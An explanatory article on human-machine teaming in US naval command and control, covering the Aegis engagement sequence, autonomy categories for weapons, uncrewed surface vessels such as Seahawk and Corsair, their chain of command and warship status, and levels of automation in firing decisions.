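# Human-machine teaming in naval command and control under attack

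## Combat information centres, uncrewed vessels and the terms of command

Human-machine teaming in naval command and control is the sharing of work between people and automated systems in directing forces at sea. Command and control (C2) means the authority, people, procedures and equipment by which a commander directs those forces. People and machines form a team when each depends on the other's output. For example, a radar computer draws a line on a screen, an officer judges what the line represents, and the computer calculates where a missile would have to go to intercept the object. Navies have worked roughly this way since the 1960s. More recently, they have begun placing some of the machines on separate, uncrewed vessels.

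A warship's crew compiles the tactical picture and controls the weapons in the combat information centre (CIC). The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an undated course for junior officers, lists the CIC's five functions as gathering, processing, displaying, evaluating and passing on information. Its inputs include radar, sonar, intercepted radio signals, lookouts' reports and weather forecasts. The course is old (it still mentions the F-14 fighter, which the Navy retired in 2006), and job titles vary between ships and navies, but the work remains broadly the same. Under the U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)* (2026), enlisted specialists still run the CIC's radars, identification equipment and displays.

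### One contact, from detection to assessment

Suppose a destroyer's radar picks up an aircraft, or something like one, that nobody aboard expected.

On a ship with Aegis, the combat system of American destroyers and cruisers, computers do much of the early work. After the radar detects an object, a component called Command and Decision merges data from several sensors into one track file. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes this process. A track is the stored record of one object's position, course, speed and assigned identity. An operator called an air detector-tracker follows it at a console, and a tracking supervisor is responsible for its accuracy. Every later step relies on this record, including the decision whether to fire, which an officer will probably make without ever seeing the aircraft.

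Tracks also arrive from other ships and aircraft. A tactical data link, such as Link 16, is a radio network through which units share tracks and orders, so that a contact on one ship's radar appears on the others' screens. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, covers tracks from a ship's own sensors and tracks from other units under one heading. The older training course explains that all units measure from an agreed spot, the data link reference point, so that their plots line up. "Red 030 100" means 30 miles west and 100 miles north of that point. If a ship has its own position wrong, it will report contacts to the group in the wrong place, even when its radar measurements are accurate.

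Some ships use the cooperative engagement capability to share radar returns as well as tracks. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) explained that this lets a ship launch a weapon at a target its own sensors cannot detect.

Next, the identification operator has to establish what the contact is. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers with a code, which may also give the aircraft's type, unit, mission and altitude. The crew treats a valid answer as a sign that the aircraft is friendly. According to the air warfare lesson in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an aircraft that does not reply may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a faulty transponder. When there is no reply, the operator therefore needs other evidence. Some of it comes from the electronic warfare supervisor,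 whose team picks up the contact's radar emissions and checks them against lists of known transmitters. Any threatening emitter is reported straight to the tactical action officer.

The tactical action officer (TAO) makes the main evaluation in the CIC of whether a contact endangers the ship and how urgent the danger is. On Aegis ships, an air warfare coordinator manages the air picture and brings the TAO a recommendation. The TAO acts for the commanding officer, who appoints TAOs in writing and usually gives them authority to release weapons. *Detect to Engage Sequence*, a Navy training text, makes the TAO responsible for the proper use of those weapons when the commanding officer is absent. A CIC watch officer runs the room during peacetime steaming, but in wartime, or when the crew goes to battle stations, the TAO takes charge of it and carries out the commanding officer's directions.

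If the TAO decides to engage, the ship's weapons coordinator passes the order to the missile or gun teams. According to Watermolen, operators select the weapon, and the Weapon Control System calculates the timing, the intercept point and the firing parameters. The crew can also adjust the system's automatic reactions by entering, in advance, rules which *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* calls doctrine. After the launch, the radar keeps following the target so that the result can be assessed. If the track drops into the sea and the emissions stop, the engagement is over. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether to shoot again.

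Naval writers call all this the detect-to-engage sequence, or the kill chain. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023) explains that it is called a chain because the decisions and actions are connected, and an interruption at any stage can break the process. An attacker could therefore interfere at several points, for example by jamming a data link or crowding the screens with more tracks than the watch can evaluate. Errors at one stage also affect later ones. If the identification is wrong, the firing calculation will be just as exact, but the missile will go to the wrong aircraft.

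### Remote control, autonomy and the human in the loop

The terms for uncrewed vessels are looser. Under remote control, an operator continuously steers the vessel by radio. Under supervised autonomy, the vessel's software steers and avoids traffic while a person watches and can step in. A fully autonomous vessel carries out its task after launch without further instructions. One voyage can include all three. For example, an operator can steer the vessel out of harbour before software takes over in open water.

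For weapons, the usual terms place a person in relation to a "loop" of deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. The governing US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive with its own categories, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, matches the two sets of terms:

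| Common term | Category in the US directive | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or a specific group of targets |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Monitors engagements and can halt them |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets |

A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target, even though the missile homes in on it unaided. By contrast, Israel's Harpy drone could already find and attack radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), it arguably met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon.

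These categories describe how a weapon finds and engages targets, and they fit whole vessels badly. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a surveillance vessel that crossed the Pacific on its own. But it covers autonomous functions on armed craft that people steer remotely. A phrase like "autonomous warship" therefore leaves unclear whether the autonomy extends to the weapons.

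Inspecting the machine will not always show the operator's role either. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone, which the defence company Anduril has marketed with an operator on the loop and which can reportedly fly a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. In practice, the force using the drone has put a human in the loop, and could presumably remove them by changing its procedures and some settings.

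Even the semi-autonomous category has an unclear boundary. The directive lets an operator approve a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of drones flying towards a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the original approval covers a search for the individual tanks, and the same question would arise if a flotilla scattered.

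The Congressional Research Service stresses that US policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior review of covered systems before development and again before fielding. Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the department has never said so outright. In June 2026 the White House ordered a review and update of the directive within 90 days. That month Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, said that a revised targeting doctrine describes a future shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring. A Pentagon official replied that a human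 is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two accounts can both be true, since the official was describing present practice and the doctrine looks ahead.

### Kinds of uncrewed vessel

Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) are easiest to sort by size, which largely determines how far they can go and what they can carry. The smallest are boats for patrol, surveillance or attack. One of these, the Corsair, made by the American company Saronic, is 24 feet long. WorkBoat's *Saronic awarded 392 million Navy contract* gives it a payload of about 1,000 pounds, a range of 1,000 nautical miles and a speed above 35 knots. Ukraine has loaded other small boats with explosives and steered them into Russian ships in the Black Sea.

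Medium and large uncrewed vessels are closer to small ships than to the smaller uncrewed craft, which crewed ships carry to sea to extend their own reach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026), the larger vessels sail directly from the pier and take on work that might otherwise need a crewed ship. The Navy wants to use them as extra sensor platforms and missile magazines, spreading its sensors and weapons over more hulls. According to press accounts quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the missiles were expected to come in a containerised four-cell launcher able to fire Tomahawks.

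The US Navy ran separate programmes for medium and large uncrewed vessels until 2025, when it merged them into the Modular Attack Surface Craft. In March 2026 it replaced that programme with a "marketplace" for medium vessels, which had to carry 25 tons of payload for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots. *All About the Navy’s MUSV* (Collins, 2026) says the payload should fit in at least two 40-foot containers, which crews could swap to suit the mission. Under the Navy's shipbuilding plan, which Collins quotes, the vessels would scout, screen, deceive and strike. The Romulus, a design from the shipbuilder HII, has a long open deck aft for such containers. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Takes First Big Unmanned Step, Buying 30 Production MUSV Hulls* lists mine countermeasures and defence against drones among the Romulus's intended uses. It could also launch other uncrewed craft.

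Uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) pose a different command problem because seawater blocks most radio, so a submerged vehicle is usually out of contact and has to work from the instructions it left with. The US Navy has used UUVs to survey the undersea battlespace since the 1990s, according to The Cipher Brief. One, the Razorback, goes into water too shallow, too deep or too dangerous for a submarine. It is much smaller than the Orca, an extra-large UUV that the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) grouped with the Navy's large surface vessels.

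### Automation aboard

On the medium vessels, software handles most of what a bridge watch would do. The Navy's sea trials in the summer of 2026 tested whether each boat could perceive its surroundings, follow the international collision regulations and complete a long mission, as ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* reports. Chris Miller, the acting head of the Navy's robotic systems portfolio, said the boats had to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. That averages about 14 knots, well below the 25 knots in the requirement.

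Software also has to take over monitoring from the engineers. Military Times' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026) describes a requirement that each vessel monitor its own condition and report it to the control station, but nobody is aboard to repair faults. Congress has therefore required a demonstration in which the propulsion and electrical systems of medium and large vessels run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance. That is about seven times as long as a transit of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes 100 hours.

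Under the same requirement, the vessel must also stop all radio emissions on order and carry on operating, which matters more for command. Silence makes the vessel harder to find, but it also means that the vessel cannot report what it sees and the people in charge of it cannot check what it is doing.

People usually still choose the mission and decide whether to use weapons. An uncrewed missile carrier would provide the launch tubes, but under the Pentagon's stated policy a person elsewhere would decide whether to fire the missiles. This requires a working communications link and an accurate picture of the situation at both ends.

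### The fleet in December 2026

By December 2026 the US Navy had a few large prototypes at sea and 30 medium vessels on order. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) reports that in September the Navy ordered ten each from Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII) and Saronic, at an average of $40 million apiece, with the first due before the end of September 2027. The Navy hopes to go from four such vessels to 30 in the Indo-Pacific by 2030. Its record is a reason for caution. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that decades of research had produced few acquisition programmes, and blamed changing leadership and shifting priorities. The trials that led to the order are good evidence that the vessels can avoid other ships and keep going. The abilities that the Navy named publicly did not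 include coping with jamming, false signals or attack, although it did not publish the full list. An enemy would try all three against the uncrewed vessels and the CIC that depends on them, and it remains an open question whether the team would still work.

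## Where uncrewed vessels sit in the chain of command

The captain of a destroyer in a carrier strike group runs the ship, but officers elsewhere in the group direct its part in air defence or submarine hunting. An uncrewed vessel joins the same arrangement with no captain aboard, so navies have to decide who does each part of the captain's job.

### Composite warfare and command by negation

The U.S. Navy divides command of a battle among several officers under a system called composite warfare. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Closing the Seams in Naval Integration*, the senior officer in charge of an operation becomes the officer in tactical command. In a strike group this is normally the admiral, who keeps overall command and can delegate parts of the fight to warfare commanders. One handles air and missile defence, another handles enemy ships, and a third handles submarines.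 The admiral can appoint more for information warfare or strikes on land. This lets the group fight several threats at once without sending every decision through one person.

Some groups merge these posts. The staff of a destroyer squadron often serves as the sea combat commander, who handles both ships and submarines. An article summarised in CIMSEC's *A New DESRON Staff* criticised that role as too narrow and argued that a strike group needs several trained staffs that can each manoeuvre and fight part of the force, some of them well ahead of the carrier. Uncrewed vessels would probably strengthen that argument, since they add more vessels to direct far from the flagship.

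Warfare commanders work under command by negation. If the surface warfare commander sees an unidentified boat closing on the group, the commander sends a helicopter to look at it and tells the admiral, without waiting for permission. The helicopter goes unless the admiral objects. This saves time and lets the group keep fighting when radios fail, because subordinates already have the authority to act and know the admiral's intentions. But an admiral who cannot hear the report cannot veto the action.

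An admiral who is content to let a subordinate officer act during a radio blackout has no particular reason to give an uncrewed vessel the same freedom. Delegating to an officer formally resembles having a human on the loop, but the officer understands the purpose of the operation, can notice that circumstances have changed, and will have to account for the decision afterwards. Software has whatever rules and training its makers and operators gave it.

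### Four kinds of authority over one vessel

It helps to separate four powers over an uncrewed vessel: preparing it for service, giving it a mission, steering it, and releasing its weapons.

A type commander is the admiral responsible for preparing one kind of force. For surface ships in the Pacific, this is the commander of Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet, whose job is to "man, train, and equip" them (Alfaro, 2026, *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command*). The type commander supplies ready ships to fleet commanders, who decide how to use them. A fleet commander can place a vessel in a strike group, whose admiral can pass it to a warfare commander for a particular task.

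Uncrewed vessels can be steered by someone much lower in the chain of command. In April 2026 a petty officer, Jesse Osborne, operated the medium vessel Seahawk through a "local teleoperated control system" (Plummer, 2026, *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*). Osborne was a robotics warfare specialist, a new enlisted trade for people who operate and maintain uncrewed systems.

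An uncrewed vessel's weapons can be controlled separately from its navigation. During RIMPAC 2026, a multinational exercise around Hawaii, a wind-powered Saildrone Surveyor launched two missiles in coordination with the Theodore Roosevelt strike group. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy launches missiles from its first drone sailboat* (2026) reports that the launch used the Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System. With such a system, the person overseeing the boat's course need not be involved in the decision to fire.

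Responsibility for an uncrewed vessel on a single voyage could be split among a vice admiral in San Diego, a rear admiral on the carrier, a petty officer at a console and, if the vessel carried missiles, a destroyer's tactical action officer. On a crewed destroyer, the captain is responsible for the steering, the weapons and much of the crew's training. Splitting these jobs can lead to disagreement. For example, a squadron might want a vessel back for engine work while the strike group wants it to stay on station.

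In *Manned-Unmanned Teaming in Distributed Maritime Operations*, Nissen and Gallup (2019) expected different platforms, services and even nations to try to control the same units at the same time. They simulated a joint task force on surveillance missions, with crewed ships and both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. They ran 24 combinations of conditions 50 times each and measured eight aspects of performance. The force's organisation, the degree of autonomy and how much units depended on one another all had major effects on the results. The model contained no uncrewed ships, so the results support the general point that organisation matters but don't show which structure a navy should adopt.

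### Squadrons under commanders, divisions under lieutenants

The US Navy has so far put uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) in specialist units and lent them out. *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026), testimony to the Senate, described a model made up of the type commander, Surface Development Group One and the USV squadrons. Captain Garrett Miller, who commanded the group in 2026, described its work as "operationalizing" the vessels for the fleet.

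Three squadrons do most of this work:

| Unit | Craft and role | Base |
|---|---|---|
| USV Squadron 1 | Tests medium vessels and brings them into fleet operations | Port Hueneme, California |
| USV Squadron 3 | Parent of Divisions 31, 32 and 33; Division 32 mostly uses small craft | San Diego |
| USV Squadron 7 | Oversees small craft | San Diego |

Squadron 1 dates from 2022. In July 2025 it operated the prototypes Mariner, Ranger, Sea Hunter and Seahawk (Williams, 2025, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One Holds Change of Command Ceremony*). Squadron 7 dates from April 2025. It reports to Miller's group, and its craft include the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) (Millar, 2025, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 7 Established!*).

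On 22 January 2026 three lieutenants, Konstantine Glaros, Sarah Weinstein and Joseph Gruber, took command of Divisions 31, 32 and 33. They report to the commander of Squadron 3. A lieutenant is a fairly junior officer who, on a destroyer, would more likely run a department than the ship. The Navy had a practical reason to push command down to that level, because it had too many small USVs to give each one a captain. Its stock grew from four to almost 400 during 2025, according to figures from Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander in DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal*.

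In June 2026, sailors from Division 32, one such unit, took GARCs to Poland for the Baltic exercise BALTOPS and played the enemy so that NATO crews could practise spotting and stopping the boats. *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026* (Keenan, 2026) describes the unit maintaining, launching and operating the boats. A division can therefore hold two of the four powers at once, because it both prepares and steers its craft.

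The Navy wants such squadrons in every fleet. Miller told a conference that squadrons in the Indo-Pacific would operate and maintain many of the vessels locally, with contractors leading the heavier maintenance (Stassis, 2026, *US Navy unmanned surface vessel fleet to grow sevenfold in Indo-Pacific*).

The Navy's command structure for uncrewed vessels is unfinished above squadron level. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's most senior officer, described an "unmanned dilemma" in February 2026 over how to organise these systems. The aviation, surface and undersea communities each run their own, and Caudle has suggested a single commander to coordinate them. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* quotes an objection from Bradley Martin, a retired captain at the research organisation RAND. Martin saw some value in an advocate for the technology but thought it might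 be better to leave the vessels with the existing communities, because everyone would learn to work with them and there would be one fewer headquarters to coordinate. On present evidence, Martin's argument is the stronger one within a strike group, where uncrewed vessels have to work with crewed ships daily. A central commander might do more good in buying and supporting the vessels.

A US House draft of the annual defence bill would require the Navy to verify that it has worked out how to use an uncrewed surface vessel before accepting one. Senators went further and proposed allowing a combatant command for robotic systems under a four-star officer, according to MarineLink's *When it Comes to Autonomous Boats*.

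### Seahawk and the Theodore Roosevelt

The first real test of the arrangement in a carrier strike group began in the autumn of 2026. Seahawk is a 145-ton trimaran, about 42 metres long, built by Leidos. In January Miller promised that it and its older sister, Sea Hunter, would come "under fleet control" (Breaking Defense, *No longer ‘experimental’*, 2026). On 14 April the acquisition community, which had been experimenting with Seahawk, transferred it to the operational fleet at a signing ceremony (Eshleman, *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*, 2026). Five days later Osborne's unit, USV Division 13, was training with it alongside the Roosevelt group.

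Much of the preparation concerned fuel. That spring the oiler USNS Guadalupe refuelled Seahawk off southern California as the smaller vessel followed behind. Miller, quoted in Naval News' *U.S. Navy drills in at-sea USV fueling ahead of CSG deployment*, said the vessel had to keep up with a strike group: "It can't be an anchor." The destroyer USS Chafee later practised the same manoeuvre. Fuel is also a command problem. Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, told Breaking Defense that Seahawk is slower than the carrier and may need fuel more often than the other ships. An admiral who wants to move fast must then leave it behind, slow the group down, or send it ahead.

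Accounts conflict on whether Seahawk took part in RIMPAC. *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes Roosevelt personnel operating Seahawk there and cites a September release from Leidos. But in its release of 8 September, Leidos (2026) named Sea Hunter as the only medium USV in the exercise and described Seahawk's work with the strike group separately. Because Bloomberg was relying on Leidos, the company's own wording is more reliable, and Seahawk probably did not take part. The Roosevelt did, which may explain the mix-up.

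Reports also differ on when the group sailed. The Straits Times reported that the carrier left San Diego for the Middle East in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives 8 October. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced on 14 October that a large uncrewed vessel was with the group, but he did not name it. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* noted that the Navy had not disclosed the vessel's payload either. The vessel is almost certainly Seahawk, because the Navy had announced the pairing in April and a person familiar with the ship confirmed it to Bloomberg.

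Less is publicly known about the payload. Leidos delivered Seahawk unarmed in 2021, with surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. Cao's remark, "Imagine having more guns out there", may refer to weapons now on board, but it could equally describe what the Navy hopes to do later. Before the deployment, Martin doubted that the Navy was ready to have Seahawk fire anything.

Leidos says that the vessel operates within the strike group's command-and-control framework and can switch to alternate communications paths. That suggests the admiral can assign it missions much as he or she would any escort. The Navy has not published which warfare commander it works for, where its operators sit, or how far from the carrier it usually sails. Given its antisubmarine sensors, it would probably work for the officer in charge of hunting submarines, but this is a guess, and a different payload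 could put it under another commander.

### Task Force 59's Corsairs

The Corsair has already been used in war under a different kind of unit, Task Force 59, which began fielding it in late March 2026. The Fifth Fleet set up the task force in Bahrain in 2021. It brings uncrewed systems and AI into operations around the Middle East, combining testing with daily patrols. In January 2024 it added Task Group 59.1, which pairs the systems with human operators and was first led by a lieutenant, according to U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Task Force 59 Launches New Unmanned Task Group 59.1* (2024).

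On 8 June an Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman during a patrol near the Strait of Hormuz. A Corsair, an autonomous boat, picked up both crew members, carried them to another spot on the water and waited while a helicopter hoisted them aboard. The rescue took about two hours. Captain Tim Hawkins, a spokesman for U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), told DefenseScoop that Task Force 59 operated the boat and that the rescuers used whatever suitable craft was closest and quickest (*Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman*, 2026).

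We know which unit was responsible, but not much about how the boat and its operators divided the work. According to TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*, Saronic, the maker, says a Corsair can carry out a mission with minimal human interaction while operators stay in the loop over a data link. CENTCOM has not explained whether the boat found the two soldiers with its own software or somebody watching its cameras steered it to them. Picking people out of the water is delicate work at close range, so a remote operator probably took over for at least the last stretch.

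Five weeks later, on 12 July, three Corsairs hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran, which CENTCOM called the first American use of sea drones in combat. In its announcement, reproduced by gCaptain (2026), CENTCOM credited "CENTCOM forces" without naming a unit. Task Force 59 is the obvious candidate, and press reports mentioned its history alongside the attack, but neither Military Times nor gCaptain identifies who controlled the Corsairs or from where.

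The most important missing detail for judging human control is whether an operator was guiding the boats on the final approach. Because a repair yard does not move, planners could have chosen it and loaded its coordinates days earlier. The boats would then have needed no operator at the end, much like a cruise missile. Alternatively, an operator could have watched through a camera and picked the exact point of impact. Under the Pentagon's definitions, both methods would count as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But jamming would affect them very differently, and only the second would have let someone call off the attack at the last moment. CENTCOM's video of the boats approaching a pier does not settle the question, because even footage from a boat's own camera would prove only that the boat could send video, not that anyone was steering it.

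### Control from shore, ship or aircraft

Where the operator sits changes how quickly they can react, who is in danger and how much they know about the surroundings.

A shore station beyond the horizon usually controls an uncrewed boat through a satellite, which adds a delay. If the satellite is in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up, the boat's video must travel up to it and down to the operator, and the operator's command must return the same way. At the speed of light, this takes at least 0.48 seconds. A Corsair at 35 knots moves almost 9 metres in that time, slightly more than its own length. Encryption and video processing add to the delay, while satellites in low orbit can cut the travel time to well under a tenth of a second. Half a second hardly matters when an operator is sending a new waypoint to a vessel in open water, but it matters a great deal when the operator is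 steering by hand between piers.

A direct radio link from a host ship has almost no travel delay, but the Earth's curve limits its range. For antennas at heights *h₁* and *h₂* in metres, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√*h₁* + √*h₂*). A ship's antenna at 30 metres and a boat's at 4 metres can reach each other across about 31 kilometres, or 17 nautical miles. An aircraft at 3,000 metres could reach the same boat from about 234 kilometres, or 126 nautical miles. Martin's question of whether to keep Seahawk close in or over the horizon is therefore partly about who can control it. Beyond about 17 nautical miles, operators on a ship with an antenna at 30 metres would need an aircraft, a satellite or another relay.

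Exposure to attack, however, favors control from shore. People there can be thousands of miles from the fighting, although their satellite link passes through several points that an enemy can attack. Operators on a warship share its danger, and their transmissions may help an enemy find it. According to MarineLink, every operator and technician aboard also needs a bunk and meals, which create work for others. Operators in an aircraft can move away from a threat, but they have to stay within radio range of the boat and go home for fuel. A patrol lasting days would need a rota of aircraft, with a handover of control at each change.

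The host ship has the clearest advantage in local knowledge. Its CIC already has the tracks, the weather and the admiral's latest orders, and an operator can ask the tactical action officer a question across the room. A shore team sees only what the links deliver. An aircraft crew may have an excellent view of the water but little time to study it, because they are also flying and running their own sensors. At RIMPAC, the Saildrone paired its sensors with an MH-60S helicopter to identify a simulated threat. The two shared information, but the helicopter did not necessarily control the boat.

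Gassler and Trinque told the Senate that crewed ships will "assure command and control" of uncrewed systems in the hardest combat conditions. This makes sense for reducing delay and using local knowledge, but it also makes the uncrewed vessels dependent on the ships that an enemy most wants to sink, so the group needs a plan for losing the controlling ship. It is probably best for shore teams to run routine transits and for a nearby ship to take control for the fight. The teams would need to practise the handover, because each may briefly believe that the other has control of the vessel.

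### Britain and Ukraine

The Royal Navy has grouped some of its uncrewed craft by task. Its Mine and Threat Exploitation Group runs crewless minehunting boats together with the divers and specialists who deal with what the boats find. The American squadrons are instead organised around the vessels, which they lend to commanders with many different tasks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Maritime Power* (2026), Britain's main statement of naval doctrine, commits the Royal Navy to blending crewed, uncrewed and autonomous forces into a "hybrid navy". It lists uncrewed and remotely piloted systems among the less traditional capabilities, with cyber and information warfare, and treats maritime power as something the army and air force also deliver.

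Ukraine's best-known sea drones have belonged mainly to agencies outside its navy. The Security Service of Ukraine developed and operates the Sea Baby, and military intelligence operates the Magura. The foreword to *UK Maritime Power* credits Ukraine, a country without a traditional navy, with confining a traditional naval power to its bases. Small agencies that build and operate their own boats can change tactics quickly because they have few superiors to consult. But this arrangement suits raids on ports and anchored ships better than operations in a strike group, where an uncrewed vessel must avoid the escorts, stay out of their lines of fire and appear correctly on everyone's screens.

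### Is a vessel with nobody aboard a warship?

The split in authority also causes a legal difficulty. Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship by four tests. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry the external marks of its nationality, be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name appears on the service list, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not joined the convention but accepts its navigation rules as customary law.

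On the high seas, a warship is immune from the jurisdiction of every state but its own. Other government ships on non-commercial service have the same immunity, so an unarmed surveillance vessel does not need warship status for this protection. When a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea in 2016, the Pentagon demanded it back as a "sovereign immune vessel". Warship status matters more for an armed vessel, because the traditional law of naval warfare largely reserves the right to attack and capture ships at sea for warships and military aircraft.

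On a strict reading, "manned by a crew" means people on board, which is all the drafters had in mind. The requirement grew out of efforts to end privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. A disciplined crew under a named officer gave other states somebody to hold responsible. On this reading, an uncrewed vessel could be government property or a weapon, but not a warship.

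The opposing reading starts from the same purpose. The article does not specify where the crew must be, and a sailor at a console is under the same discipline as one at a ship's wheel. Division 32 comes close to meeting each test. Its GARCs belong to the Navy, a commissioned lieutenant commands the unit, enlisted specialists operate the boats, and in Poland one of its sailors fixed an American flag to a GARC before launch.

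This second reading is more persuasive because it keeps the accountability that the rule was meant to secure, but it is most convincing when somebody is actually controlling the vessel. The medium prototypes in the 2026 trials had to run for about 26 hours on a single input, and it is harder to say that anyone was manning them in the twentieth hour. A supporter could answer that the responsible officer was still on duty and able to step in, but that holds only while the link works. Contractors would be a bigger problem, because civilian operators are not under regular armed forces discipline, wherever they work. Gassler and Trinque told senators that the Navy was exploring vessels that companies would operate, and some that companies would also own. Ukraine's Sea Baby may not meet the first test, since the Security Service is not part of the armed forces in the ordinary sense.

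A third approach treats the craft as an extension of the unit that launched it, like a ship's boat or a torpedo, so it doesn't matter that it has no crew. This fits the Corsairs at Bandar Abbas well, because they were on a one-way mission and the lawfulness of the strike would depend on the people who ordered it and the target they chose. Seahawk is a poor fit because it is too big for another ship to carry, leaves from its own pier and may work far from the rest of the group. If it ever carries missiles, the Navy would do well to decide in advance which officer commands it. The four-way split of authority leaves at least two candidates: the head of the unit that operates it and the warfare commander who gives it orders.

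## How decisions are divided between people and automation

Software does part of the work on any naval vessel, and navies have to decide which part. Describing a ship as "highly automated" does not specify this, because a destroyer's computers can build nearly all of the air picture while the decision to fire remains entirely with an officer.

### Four stages of one engagement

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard way of describing how decisions are divided between people and automation. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately at each stage.

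The model uses a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, which is what "human in the loop" usually means. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving people. "Human on the loop" can refer to either level 6 or level 7, but an officer who gets ten seconds to object before a launch has more control than one who learns of it as it happens and can only try to abort it.

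Here is the model applied to one unidentified track closing on an Aegis ship:

| Stage | Software's work | People's work if an officer approves the shot | People's work under automatic fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detects the object, starts a track, sends the IFF query | Adjust the radar and weed out false tracks | The same |
| Analysing it | Merges sensor data, calculates course and speed, proposes an identity | Check the identity against radio calls and radar emissions | Check it if there is time |
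| Choosing an action | Compares the track with pre-set rules | The tactical action officer (TAO) decides whether to engage | The captain approved the rule earlier; the TAO can veto the shot |
| Carrying it out | Calculates the intercept and guides the missile | Give the firing command | Watch, and stop the engagement if necessary |

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge each setting first by its effect on people's workload, grasp of the situation, vigilance and skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a mistake. They accepted extensive automation in the first two stages if it was reliable. They were more cautious about the third stage when mistakes could do serious harm, except when nobody has time to respond. Missile defence is a difficult case because mistakes can do serious harm and there may also be no time for a person to respond.

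A tactical action officer who approves every shot formally has full control over the decision to fire, but if software did the analysis, the officer is approving the software's conclusion.

### Aegis, from manual to automatic

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the clearest public account of Aegis's settings. Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, and describes four settings. In Manual, operators work through the engagement themselves. In Semi-Auto, the software handles part of the process and a person fires. Auto SM automates more of the process, but a person must still act before a missile is launched. Auto-Special is the only one of the four that puts the human "on the loop", meaning that Aegis fires at any track that fits the rule unless somebody intervenes.

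P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists different modes, including a "casualty" mode in which the system does whatever it calculates will save the ship. Scharre's version is probably the better guide because it is later and is based on a demonstration by Aegis instructors. The Navy updates Aegis often, though, so the mode labels on a ship today may differ.

A captain can set the level of automation separately for different kinds of target through engagement doctrine statements. Each statement describes a kind of target and how the system should treat it. One can require a person's approval before the system fires at an aircraft, while another lets it fire automatically at sea-skimming missiles. The crew can activate the statements singly or in groups.

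The description of the target rests on things that the ship can measure or has recorded: speed, altitude, bearing, range and identity. Real statements are secret, but an invented one might tell the system to engage any air track that is

- faster than 450 knots,
- below 300 feet,
- between bearings 040 and 100,
- within 15 nautical miles, and
- without a friendly identity.

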